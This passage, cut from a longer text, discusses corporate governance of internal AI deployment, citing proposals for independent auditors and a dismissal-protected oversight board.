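They may not ask. Gomez and colleagues note that it is hard to keep auditors independent in fast-moving, founder-led companies. Stix and colleagues recommend a dedicated board to oversee internal deployment, alongside a team that handles the daily work. Board members would need protection from dismissal by the executives whose decisions they examine.
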